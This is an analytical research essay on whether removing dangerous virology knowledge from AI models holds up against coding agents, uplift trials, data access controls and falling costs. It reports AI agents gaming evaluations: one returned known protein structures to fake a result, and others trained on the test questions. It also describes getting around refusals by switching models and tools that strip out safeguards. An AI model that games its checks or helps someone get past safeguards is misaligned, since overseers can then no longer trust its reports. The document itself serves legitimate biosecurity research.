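*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black and published by the research organisation GovAI, reports the closest test of this. Black was the expert who had spent several weeks on Evo 2. Lukosiute, who had no background in biology, tried to reproduce his result with the agent Claude Code over a weekend in March 2026. The agent assembled the data, ran the training and improved the model's predictions of viral sequences, with no refusals or questions about the purpose of the work. The computing cost about $760, and the agent perhaps another $100.

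The improvement was modest. The model's median perplexity fell from 3.61 to 2.44 on sequences used in training, but only from 3.60 to 3.09 on sequences it had not seen, and the latter change was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The model was still improving when Lukosiute stopped the run, so longer training might have given a clearer result. Righetti and colleagues think the fine-tuned model poses little risk because other public models already outperform it.

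Lukosiute was also not a beginner, since she had worked as an AI engineer. She and the agent could use fine-tuning code that another team had published after Black did his work. Some of the time saved may have come from that code, and only a controlled study could separate its effect from the agent's. The experiment suggests that an attacker who knows AI can manage without knowing much biology. But supporters of removal mostly hope to stop biologists who have never trained a model, and the experiment included no one like that.

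### What agents can do alone

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents train models without human help. Each agent got a small language model that had only been through its initial training, a test on which to raise the model's score, internet access and ten hours on one H100 chip (up to about $30 to rent for that time). The agent had to find its own data and choose its own methods. The study used four models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven tests covering subjects such as mathematics, programming and science.

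The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the weighted average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The official versions of the same models, which their developers had fine-tuned for general use, scored 51.1%. But agents were improving quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, reached 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, reached 17.1%.

Much of the gain probably didn't come from new knowledge. Showing the original models a few worked examples raised their average to 18.1% without any training, so the agents may mainly have taught the models to answer in the right format. The test most like WMDP-Bio was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which guessing scores 25%. Models trained by Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 25.5% on it, compared with 36.2% for the official versions. These scores are poor evidence that agents could teach a model scientific knowledge it lacks.

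But recovering removed knowledge may be easier than this. Undoing unlearning takes only a few dozen training steps. Restoring a filtered model means teaching it a single subject, and agents did best on narrow goals. For example, one agent trained a model to score 89% on a test of using software functions, compared with 67% for the official version.

Newer agents do better. Gao, Yu and colleagues report in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) that GPT-5.5 scored 27.8% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.4% on an updated version of the test. They used a less powerful chip but downloaded useful datasets in advance and gave the agents written guidance, so the scores aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. The guidance came from *AutoTrainess* (2026), which turns human know-how about training into reusable instructions and reports that agents did better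 with them.

Gao and colleagues also trained a 35-billion-parameter model to do this work, using 324 recorded sessions of stronger models carrying out similar tasks. Its score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, slightly above their figure for GPT-5.5. They ran it on their own machines, so no provider could refuse their requests or notice suspicious ones. Skill that once took a person years to acquire can therefore end up in a file that others can copy.

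### Rebuilding a biological tool from its description

In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio published *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on a more demanding task. Each agent had to build and train a biological AI tool using either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing it. The team gave each agent the training data and 12 hours on one modest chip, but no internet access.

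The experiment tested one function from each of three tools. The simplest tool was a closed-source program that designs molecules. ProteinMPNN proposes an amino acid sequence for a protein of a given shape. RFdiffusion3, the most complex, generates protein structures. Each of four agents made three attempts at each tool under each condition, for a total of 72 attempts. The table gives the average score with the full paper, as a percentage of the original tool's score.

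| Agent | Molecule designer | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.6%, by looking up known structures |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 99.9% | 76.7% | 18.2% |
| Average cost per attempt, all agents | $12.73 | $19.22 | $31.24 |

A score above 100% means only that the agent concentrated on the chosen measure, which the original developers had less reason to do. No attempt clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3, but its published training code also scored zero when the researchers ran it unmodified on the same chip for 12 hours, so the task may have been too large for that chip and time limit.

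Building a tool from scratch generally takes more engineering than fine-tuning an existing one, so the first two columns suggest that engineering is a weak obstacle to recovery. They are weaker evidence about the rest of an attacker's work, because the team supplied the data and a way to measure progress. Some agents may also have remembered ProteinMPNN from their own training. An automated check found signs of this in 17 of the 24 attempts at that tool, but in only three of the 24 attempts at the molecule designer.

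The team also tried a fifth agent, Claude Fable 5, but it refused the task. An attacker can get around such a refusal by choosing another agent. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T are open-weight models, and Kimi K3 did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on ProteinMPNN.

Using a biological tool takes less skill than building or modifying one. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents for RAND in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* They found that the agents could begin to operate such tools, which could lower the expertise an attacker needs.

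### Finding the data and checking the result

In the Evo 2 experiment, the agent noticed that a dataset was missing, which the original researchers had deliberately withheld. It asked whether to contact them, then rebuilt a similar dataset from public sources when Lukosiute told it to. Withholding a prepared dataset adds little work for an attacker if an agent can reassemble it.

Checking was harder. The agent found a corrupted record and removed it, but after a restart it prepared the data again without removing the record. Lukosiute also missed the mistake, which wasted about eight hours of training. She could see that the results looked wrong, and her questions eventually led the agent to the cause. Black later confirmed that the dataset contained what it was supposed to. A beginner working alone would have lacked her experience with AI and his with biology.

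GPT-5.6 Sol matched the original tool's score on RFdiffusion3 by submitting a program that returned known protein structures. Muthupandiyan and colleagues discovered this by comparing the program's output with a database. Rank and colleagues caught agents training on the test questions and submitting models that someone else had already fine-tuned. A person who can't inspect the work might accept any of these as a success.

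There is similar evidence from ordinary research software. According to The Decoder, a field report from OpenAI and academic partners found that agents could modernise ageing scientific programs, but that much of the work moved from writing code to verifying results. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, say that an agent prompted to replicate a paper may not check whether its own evidence supports the paper's claims. They built a workflow to address this, so better software may reduce the problem.

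An attacker can use WMDP-Bio to check a language model only partly, because a good score would not show whether the model's advice on a practical problem was right. Someone who already knows enough to judge that advice has less need of the model, while a novice might spend months following bad advice before discovering the error. This burden probably falls most heavily on the people removal is meant to stop, but none of these experiments measures it.

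### When one person's work serves many

An attacker can avoid most of these costs if someone else has already restored the model. Suppose the first person spends $c$, $n$ people use the result, and each spends $d$ on finding it and deciding whether to trust it. The average cost per user is

$$\frac{c}{n} + d.$$

If $c$ is $6,000 and a hundred people use the model, each person's share of the cost of the original work is $60. With enough users, $d$ is almost the whole barrier.

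People already share altered models on a large scale. In May 2026, the *Financial Times* reported figures from the maker of a program that removes refusals. According to the version of the article in *The Irish Times*, he said people had used the program to create more than 3,500 altered models since its release the year before, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times. That is an average of about 3,700 downloads per model. The figures are his own, and one person may account for many downloads.

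These models had only lost their refusals, and the figures don't measure how often anyone shares a model with restored knowledge. Removing refusals is also much quicker than restoring knowledge. The newspaper removed them from one of Meta's models in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, and the program's maker said he had altered a new Google model within 90 minutes of its release.

Users can also tell more easily whether a shared model has lost its refusals than whether it has regained removed knowledge. They can ask a forbidden question and see at once whether the model answers. But a model said to have regained its virology knowledge will answer fluently whether or not it is correct, so a novice who downloads one from a stranger has to trust the stranger. This keeps $d$ higher for restored knowledge, unless a trusted source publishes the model.

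The researchers best able to restore such models have been cautious. Maiwald and colleagues did not release their trained models, filtered data or fine-tuning code, and Black's team withheld its dataset. But other people's harmless work can still help attackers. Lukosiute used fine-tuning code from a project on viruses that infect bacteria. Its developers had not restored anything dangerous but had done some of the engineering that an attacker would need.

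### Restricting access to the data

If agents can supply the engineering, data may be the hardest thing for an attacker to get. Righetti and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts protein structures. It learned from a public database that took decades to build and can't be replaced by renting more chips. They estimate that the database cost about $12 billion, while training the model cost about $1 million.

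In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose restricting the small part of new biological data that would do most to give a model dangerous abilities. They sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, with stricter controls at each higher level.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below | Open |
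| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that threaten animals cross between species or escape detection | Verified identity |
| 3 | How human viruses spread, cause disease and resist treatment | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Screening in advance |

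At the two highest levels, scientists would work inside a trusted research environment, a secure computing system where they bring their programs to the data and can take out only results that someone has checked. The operator would not let them export the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data. An independent board would write the rules, which would apply to scientists with private funding or government grants. Scientists would have guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal.

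The great majority of data would stay at level 0. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, a podcast episode with Jassi Pannu, a co-author of the proposal, puts the share that would face restrictions at about 1%. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Pannu says that legitimate researchers should have access to the restricted data, but that no one should post it "anonymously on the internet where no one can track who downloads it".

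The proposal complements filtering because neither is enough alone. An attacker can fine-tune a filtered model on the missing data if anyone can download it, as the protein experiments showed. Restricting access to the data does not remove the knowledge from a released model that has already learned from it. Using both keeps the knowledge out of the model and denies attackers the data they would need to add it. Bloomfield and colleagues say that controlling the data needed for such fine-tuning would reduce concerns about releasing models openly.

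The protein models give this some support, since they needed data from a viral family to predict its proteins well. Maiwald and colleagues also found that filtering out some families did little harm to a 650-million-parameter model's performance on the others. Controls on data from one family might therefore protect against misuse involving that family without much effect on other research, but officials would have to choose the right families.

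The proposal has serious limits. It covers only newly created data, so it would do nothing about the sequences that Lukosiute's agent collected. And it applies to sequences, structures and laboratory measurements, not to the published papers containing the knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out of their language models. Data controls therefore look more useful for future biological models than for preventing someone from restoring a language model's missing knowledge.

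Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their levels assume a model needs data closely related to a dangerous ability in order to acquire it. But some models can already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will do. If future models generalise well from unrestricted data, the levels will need revising. Other countries would also have to adopt similar rules, since data moves easily across borders.

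Restrictions could also slow useful work. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this question about the early days of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This would help once officials have recognised the outbreak, but not with earlier research that might have prepared for it.

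### How long the cost lasts

The computing cost is the easiest part of the barrier to project. If it falls by a factor of $r$ each year, a safeguard that must still cost an attacker $B$ to undo after $t$ years has to cost

$$C_0 = B\,r^t$$

today. The sceptical essay from July 2026 took $10,000 as the attacker's budget and three years as the time needed to build other defences. With costs falling by a factor of 1.4 a year, the safeguard has to cost $10,000 × 1.4³, or about $27,000, to undo today. At 4.2 a year, it has to cost about $740,000.

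The slower rate covers only improvements in chips. The faster rate multiplies it by three, an estimate of how quickly better methods reduce the computation needed to train a model to a given standard. Those methods, such as new designs and better training data, help someone building a new model but may not help an attacker limited to an existing one. The faster rate therefore fits the cost of training a replacement better than the cost of recovering the removed knowledge.

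The cost of training a replacement model still matters because it caps the cost of recovering the removed knowledge. The essay puts the cost of training Evo 2 at about $10 million. That would fall below $100,000 in a little over three years at the faster rate, or nearly 14 years at the slower rate.

The AlphaFold 2 estimate is a rough check on both. Righetti and colleagues think that training which cost about $1 million in 2021 could cost as little as $50,000 with 2026 hardware. That would be a twentyfold fall in five years, or about 1.8 times a year, which is much closer to the slower rate. The estimate covers only one model and depends on listed cloud prices and another team's more efficient training program. But it describes the cost of training much the same model again, which is closer to the attacker's position than building a better one. At this rate, a safeguard would have to cost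 about $60,000 to undo today.

No filter tested so far comes close to any of these targets, but filters could still meet them on larger models if recovery costs rise steeply with model size. The table shows how steeply costs would have to rise to meet each one for a model with 700 billion parameters, a hundred times the size of the one in *Deep Ignorance*. The exponent means the same as it did for the protein models. The last two columns start from the two published estimates for the smaller model.

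| Yearly fall in cost | Cost needed today | Exponent needed, starting from $50 | Exponent needed, starting from $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | $27,000 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 1.8 times | $60,000 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 4.2 times | $740,000 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

The protein models gave an exponent of about 1.3 overall, but only about 0.9 between the two largest. An exponent of 1.3 would be enough for a three-year barrier at the two slower rates of cost decline if the $200 estimate is right, but not at any of the rates if the $50 estimate is right. An exponent of 0.9 would be too low in every case. For a model with 70 billion parameters, a three-year barrier would require an exponent above 2 even at the slowest rate. Such a barrier is therefore conceivable for the very largest models, provided that text models behave like protein models and several uncertain numbers prove favorable.

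The same formula can show how long a barrier lasts. Extrapolating the 1.3 exponent to a protein model with 300 billion parameters gave a recovery cost of about $24,000. This cost would stay above $10,000 for about two and a half years if costs fall by a factor of 1.4 a year, a year and a half if they fall by a factor of 1.8, and seven months if they fall by a factor of 4.2.

Smooth rates like these can also mislead, because a better attack may suddenly reduce the effort an attacker needs, as a higher learning rate did for unlearning with TAR.

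These projections also leave out the cost of skill, which may have been larger than the cost of computing to begin with. On the agents' fine-tuning test, the best scores rose from about 10% to 36% among models released over roughly a year, although the test conditions changed. Nobody can convert that gain into dollars, but if agents keep improving at near this pace, the cost of skill could fall faster than the cost of computing.

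## Whether the missing knowledge would have helped an attacker

Removing knowledge from a model can prevent only the harm that the knowledge would have made possible. The uplift measured in trials is therefore an upper limit on what removal can achieve.

Let $p_f$ be someone's chance of completing a task with the full model, $p_r$ the chance with a model that lacks the relevant knowledge, and $p_0$ the chance with the internet alone. As long as the reduced model is no worse than having no model,

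$$p_f - p_r \le p_f - p_0.$$

Removing knowledge from a model can reduce attackers' success by no more than the uplift the full model gives them. Suppose novices succeed 5% of the time with the internet and 17% of the time with a full model. Removal can then lower their success rate by at most 12 percentage points, and it reaches 12 only if the reduced model is useless to them and none of them restores the missing knowledge.

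The real benefit will usually be smaller than this ceiling, because a reduced model can still explain ordinary biology and work with papers that someone pastes into the prompt. An attacker who can switch to another company's model loses only the difference between the two. The benefit can exceed the ceiling only when the reduced model gives confident wrong answers that leave a novice worse off than a search engine would.

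Uplift trials give participants either a full model or none, so they do not measure friction. No participant has to decide whether restoring the knowledge removed from a model is worth the effort.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. This did not show whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial to test that.

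The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. Half were studying a biological science. After everyone had taken a four-hour course in using language models, the researchers randomly divided them into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, with language models blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

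Both groups spent 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory during the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together modeled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease as a stand-in. The tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing the virus and measuring RNA. Staff gave participants safety training and a goal for each task, but participants had to find the methods and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

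The team's preregistered main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

Nine successes are too few to conclude from that result that the models gave no help that removal could take away. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

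The team had planned for more successes, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. The specialists and forecasters in a companion survey expected 12% and 27%. With only 6.6% of the internet group finishing, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (a rise to about 17%).

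The models look more helpful when the tasks are considered individually. The group with models had the higher success rate in four of the five. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059), and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, the share of participants who reached the step was larger in the model group.

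After seeing the results, the team combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of novices would complete some task using the internet, about 14% would complete it with a language model, or about 26% at the top of the interval. Removing knowledge from the model could then lower the completion rate for that task by at most the difference, which is most likely around 4 percentage points and probably no more than 16.

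Gains on single tasks do not simply multiply over a longer project. In the same analysis, the factor for completing all three central tasks is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), whereas multiplying three factors of 1.42 would give almost three. The likely reason is that the most capable participants tend to succeed at several tasks whichever group they are in.

The trial left out much of what an attacker would have to do. The team supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. Uplift on the missing parts could be higher or lower than the trial measured. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case, because models and people's skill in using them will improve.

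### Questions on a computer

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a far larger effect on work done at a desk. The study used two groups of novices. Ten people from subjects such as English, philosophy and political science answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. A second group of 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long coding task, either with models or without. The questions came from eight sets of tests, and participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

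Overall, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure appears to be an odds ratio. The ratio of the accuracies is about 3.5, which is the number to compare with the 1.42 from the laboratory.

The table shows four of the tasks. The experts also worked without language models.

| Task | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts |
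|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | not tested |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | not tested |

Novices using models outscored experts on three of the four tests that both groups took. On most tests, though, the best model alone outscored the novices using it. Some participants evidently rejected correct answers or didn't ask for help the model could have given.

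Long-Form Virology, in the last row, is the exception. The researchers gave every participant the published paper on which the task was based, and the advantage of having a model disappeared. This suggests that much of the uplift on other tasks came from help finding the right knowledge, which removal is meant to take away, but also that one well-chosen paper can replace that help. The evidence is weak because Zhang and colleagues accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task and some models refused to help with it.

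The study has other weaknesses. Ten people did all the written tests, some participants had experience evaluating language models, and a few found test questions posted online. Everyone knew whether they were using a model.

Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. Refusals did little to hold these novices back, so there was room for knowledge removal to add friction. The researchers also suggest that plausible but misleading answers could deter people better than refusals, which prompt users to look elsewhere. If they are right, a model that gives plausible wrong answers where knowledge was removed might hinder an attacker more than one that responds "I don't know", though it would also mislead honest users.

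### Why the results differ

The gap is more likely due to the tasks than the models, since both studies relied on much the same generation of models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. A model can fully answer a question on a virology test, and a novice who copies the answer scores the point. But someone growing cells has to keep them free of contamination and judge by eye whether they are healthy. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model.

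The internet groups also had different chances to catch up. Novices in the laboratory had eight weeks to watch videos and retry what failed, and more than half of those without models learned to grow cells. Participants answering test questions had no such practice, and their scores without models barely improved as they worked.

The models also frequently gave laboratory novices the wrong sequences and materials when the novices had to choose DNA fragments and reagents. The model group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, the model group came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet group grew more convinced that models would have helped them.

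The computer study gives a higher upper limit on how much removing knowledge could help, but the laboratory trial's limit is more relevant because an attacker has to both find good answers and do the hands-on work. If hands-on work stops most novices, removing good answers will change the outcome only for the few who could have done that work.

### Trials of planning

In most earlier trials, people wrote a plan and experts graded it. Mouton, Lucas and Guest published such an exercise for RAND in January 2024, with 36 people of varying expertise. Access to one language model slightly lowered the plans' scores and access to another slightly raised them, but neither difference was statistically significant. Participants used the public versions of the models and ran into refusals, so the results reflect the safeguards as well as the models, and are weak evidence of how much the models' knowledge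 would have helped an attacker. OpenAI ran a trial that year in which 50 people with doctorates and 50 students were given models with fewer safeguards. It also found no significant effect, though the experts gained more than the students.

Anthropic tested whether its models could help people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan. One group had basic internet resources, and another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved. Zhang and colleagues say these trials showed notable uplift. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model gave enough help to require Anthropic's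 stricter level of protection, and released it with those protections. Anthropic calls that decision precautionary.

Being unable to rule out dangerous uplift is a good reason for caution, but it gives little indication of how large the uplift is. In a group of eight to ten people, one unusually able participant can change the average considerably. A high grade also doesn't mean a plan would work. Anthropic said that even the best plan from an earlier trial in the series contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

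The most informative trials with a 2026 model also come from Anthropic. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company describes one trial in which experts wrote a full laboratory protocol for a difficult but already published virus, and another in which people with biology doctorates designed catastrophic scenarios. The protocols written with Mythos Preview were better than those written with earlier models. *Section 2*, an unofficial set of notes on the card, gives an average of 4.3 critical failures per protocol with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Second-hand accounts disagree about how people without a model scored, so the size of the uplift is uncertain. In the scenario trial, nobody produced a plan free of critical shortcomings, with or without the model, although specialists Anthropic consulted could consistently construct largely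 feasible plans. Anthropic concludes that the model multiplies abilities people already have.

None of these participants were novices, and none did any laboratory work. There seems to be no published laboratory trial with a 2026 model, though models have kept improving on written tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) reported that OpenAI's newest model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, excluding questions it refused to answer, compared with 21.6% for experts. The novices in the computer study scored 27.7% using 2025 models. If better answers lead even partly to better laboratory work, the maximum benefit of removing knowledge is higher today than Hong and colleagues' figures suggest.

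### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that its owner can't easily put into words. The idea goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who used it in 1945 to explain how buyers and sellers act on local understanding, and to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who argued in 1966 that science depends on know-how passed on through practice. Many biosecurity specialists have found the idea reassuring because they think a novice with perfect instructions would still fail, since nobody can write down how healthy cells look or how a careful hand moves.

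Brent and McKelvey, writing for RAND in 2025, think this comfort is misplaced. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia essay, sets out their argument. They break tacit knowledge into separate abilities, such as choosing between methods and working out why a step failed, and argue that a model can explain each one in words. Their main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist who built a bomb without scientific training. He learned what he needed online, dealt with repeated setbacks and kept notes for others to follow. Brent and McKelvey claim that his work was more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses.

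The Breivik example proves less than they want it to. It is a single case, chosen because he succeeded, and people who tried something similar and gave up leave no manual behind. Whether chemistry of that kind is harder than virology is also a matter of judgment. Breivik also did it without a language model. If determined amateurs can learn such things from the open internet, a model gives them little uplift, and removing its knowledge would do little to hinder them.

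Hong and colleagues' trial offers some evidence for each side. Using only the internet, 55% of novices managed to grow cells, a standard example of a skill that people supposedly have to learn from a mentor. Tacit knowledge was a weaker barrier there than the researchers had expected. Novices did much worse at assembling DNA, and the models contributed to that failure by giving wrong answers to questions that have correct ones, which is not a problem of tacit knowledge. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, in which case some of the public's protection in 2025 came only from the models' bad advice.

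Anthropic lists tacit laboratory knowledge among the factors that remain hard to quantify and says it is supporting longer studies of it.

Removal protects little if hands-on skill keeps novices out regardless of what a model can explain. If a model can talk a novice through the work, removal could take away more uplift, but only if it reaches the right material. Advice on growing cells appears throughout ordinary biology, and a filter that looks for specialised terms from papers on dangerous subjects would probably leave most of it in. A filtered model might therefore help almost as much as an unfiltered one with growing cells, the task on which Hong and colleagues found their clearest gain.

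### Who the users are

The trials mostly study novices, and the strongest argument for removal also depends on novices. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which people used Claude for biological research that could support weapons development, and all five involved working scientists.

In one case, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. When Claude refused a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

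Another researcher planned work on adapting a bird flu virus to mammals over several weeks and thousands of messages. The classifiers on the stronger models blocked such requests, so the researcher used two weaker models. Anthropic judges that these models gave limited help, mainly clerical assistance with data analysis and study design. A third user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system, which took about an hour. The other two cases involved venoms and toxins. The classifiers let most of that work through because their designers had aimed them at novices and known weapons.

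Access to knowledge was probably not the main obstacle for people like these, who had training, colleagues and, in some cases, suitable laboratories. A model without virology knowledge would have saved them less time but would hardly have stopped them. The platform in the first case could already switch to another model automatically. This supports the critics' view that a capable user can often get around a barrier in one model just by switching to another.

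The bird flu case, by contrast, suggests that a safeguard can reduce the help an expert gets from a model without stopping the work. The researcher was skilled and persistent and had disguised where the requests came from, but still got worse help. However, this safeguard was a classifier on the company's own servers, so the researcher could not retrain it.

The evidence has serious limits as a guide to who attempts misuse:

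- Anthropic does not assert that any of these scientists meant harm, and much of the research has legitimate uses.
- The company chose the cases because they were notable. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.
- It can see only its own service. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home, which is the case that matters most for removal, would never appear in its records.
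- People who gave up at the first refusal would be hard to notice, and they are the ones on whom friction works.

Press coverage went further than the report. Volz wrote of "several potential plots" in his New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, though he also reported that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate.

The absence of novices from the five cases is therefore only weak evidence that novices are not trying. The cases do show that some of the people who work hardest to get around safeguards are experts, whom removing knowledge from the model would affect least.

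### A trial of removal itself

No published trial seems to have compared people whose models differ only in whether the developer removed some knowledge. Hong and Zhang and their colleagues varied whether people had a model at all. O'Brien and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues, varied the knowledge but tested only the models. Both sides of this dispute are therefore guessing how much removing knowledge from a model changes what people can do with it.

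A suitable trial would need four groups, all with internet access:

1. The first group has no language model.
2. The second has a model that never learned a chosen subject, and may not alter or replace it.
3. The third has a model trained in the same way on unfiltered data.
4. The fourth starts with the filtered model but may restore the knowledge, download another model or hire help, at its own expense.

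The subject should be harmless but specialised, with hands-on tasks as well as written ones. The difference between the second and third groups would show what the missing knowledge is worth. The organisers could avoid telling participants which of the two models they had, which no earlier trial could do because people know whether they are using a model. The fourth group measures friction. If $p_c$ is its success rate, the share of removal's benefit that survives when people are free to work around it is

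$$s = \frac{p_f - p_c}{p_f - p_r}.$$

Suppose 17% of participants succeed with the full model, 8% with the filtered model, and 14% with the filtered model when they are allowed to work around the filter. Removal then lowers the success rate by 3 percentage points instead of 9, which is a third of its possible benefit. The organisers should also record how many people in the group allowed to work around the filter tried to restore the model, how long they took, how much they spent and when they gave up.

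A trial with paid volunteers can't reproduce the motives of someone who wants to kill people, but the organisers could randomly offer some participants $100 for success and others $5,000. If most people offered $100 stay with the filtered model and most people offered $5,000 look for a way round it, then the reward needed to make people like them try is somewhere between those amounts. Recruiting biologists who have never trained a model would make the result more useful, since removal is most likely to stop attackers with that background.

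The number of people needed makes a trial difficult. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 100 people per group if success rises from 5% to 17%, as in the computer study. It needs about 200 per group to detect the gap that Hong and colleagues saw in growing cells, and about 1,500 per group to detect a 1.42-fold rise from the 6.6% who completed their three central tasks. These sizes are enough only if removal takes away the whole uplift, so a real trial would have to be larger. Written tasks and single laboratory skills are the practical place to begin.

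Suitable models are also hard to get. The filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* are a matched pair, but they are probably too limited to help novices much. A fair test needs a more capable pair, which is expensive to train. A developer that already filters a large model could train an unfiltered version for comparison. An experimenter could instead apply unlearning to a capable open-weight model, which is much cheaper but would test the weaker form of removal.

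## From recovery cost to attacks averted

A developer deciding whether to remove knowledge needs to know how many attacks the removal would avert. A recovery cost of $50 or three weeks is not enough to work that out. No one seems to have published this calculation for knowledge removal, but Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, described a method for closed models protected by refusals, screening and account bans.

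### Turning effort into risk

Their method begins with a red team, a group of people whom the developer pays to get past its safeguards. The team tries to get answers to a set of dangerous requests, and the developer records how long each member takes. Experts on the threat estimate the other inputs: how many people make an attempt each year, how long they will persist, how likely they are to succeed after a given time, and how much harm a success does. The expected harm per year is

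$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt.$$

Here $a$ is the number of attempts a year, $D$ is the harm from one success, $f(t)$ is the distribution of how long people persist, and $p(t)$ is the chance of success after time $t$. The developer calculates $R$ for a world without the AI model and again for a world with the protected model. The difference is what the protected model adds to the risk. (The printed formula for the world without AI contains the success curve for an unprotected model, which looks like a misprint.)

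Safeguards change $p(t)$. Suppose someone makes $Q$ requests a week and needs extra time $E(r)$ to get $r$ requests past the safeguards. The delay shifts the success curve to the right:

$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

The left side is the chance of success with the protected model, and the right side is the chance with an unprotected one. On a closed model, $E(r)$ keeps growing, because the company bans accounts and repairs weaknesses. Someone who restores an open-weight model does the work once and can then ask as many questions as they like. $E(r)$ is then a constant, $E_0$, and the equation becomes

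$$p_{\text{post}}(t) = p_{\text{pre}}(t - E_0).$$

Recovery uses up $E_0$ weeks that the attacker could have spent on the rest of the project.

As an invented example, suppose there are 100 attempts a year, half lasting 10 weeks and half lasting 30. Each week of work adds 0.05 percentage points to an attempt's chance of success without AI, and 0.2 points with a full model.

| Situation (invented numbers) | Success after 10 weeks | Success after 30 weeks | Successful attacks a year |
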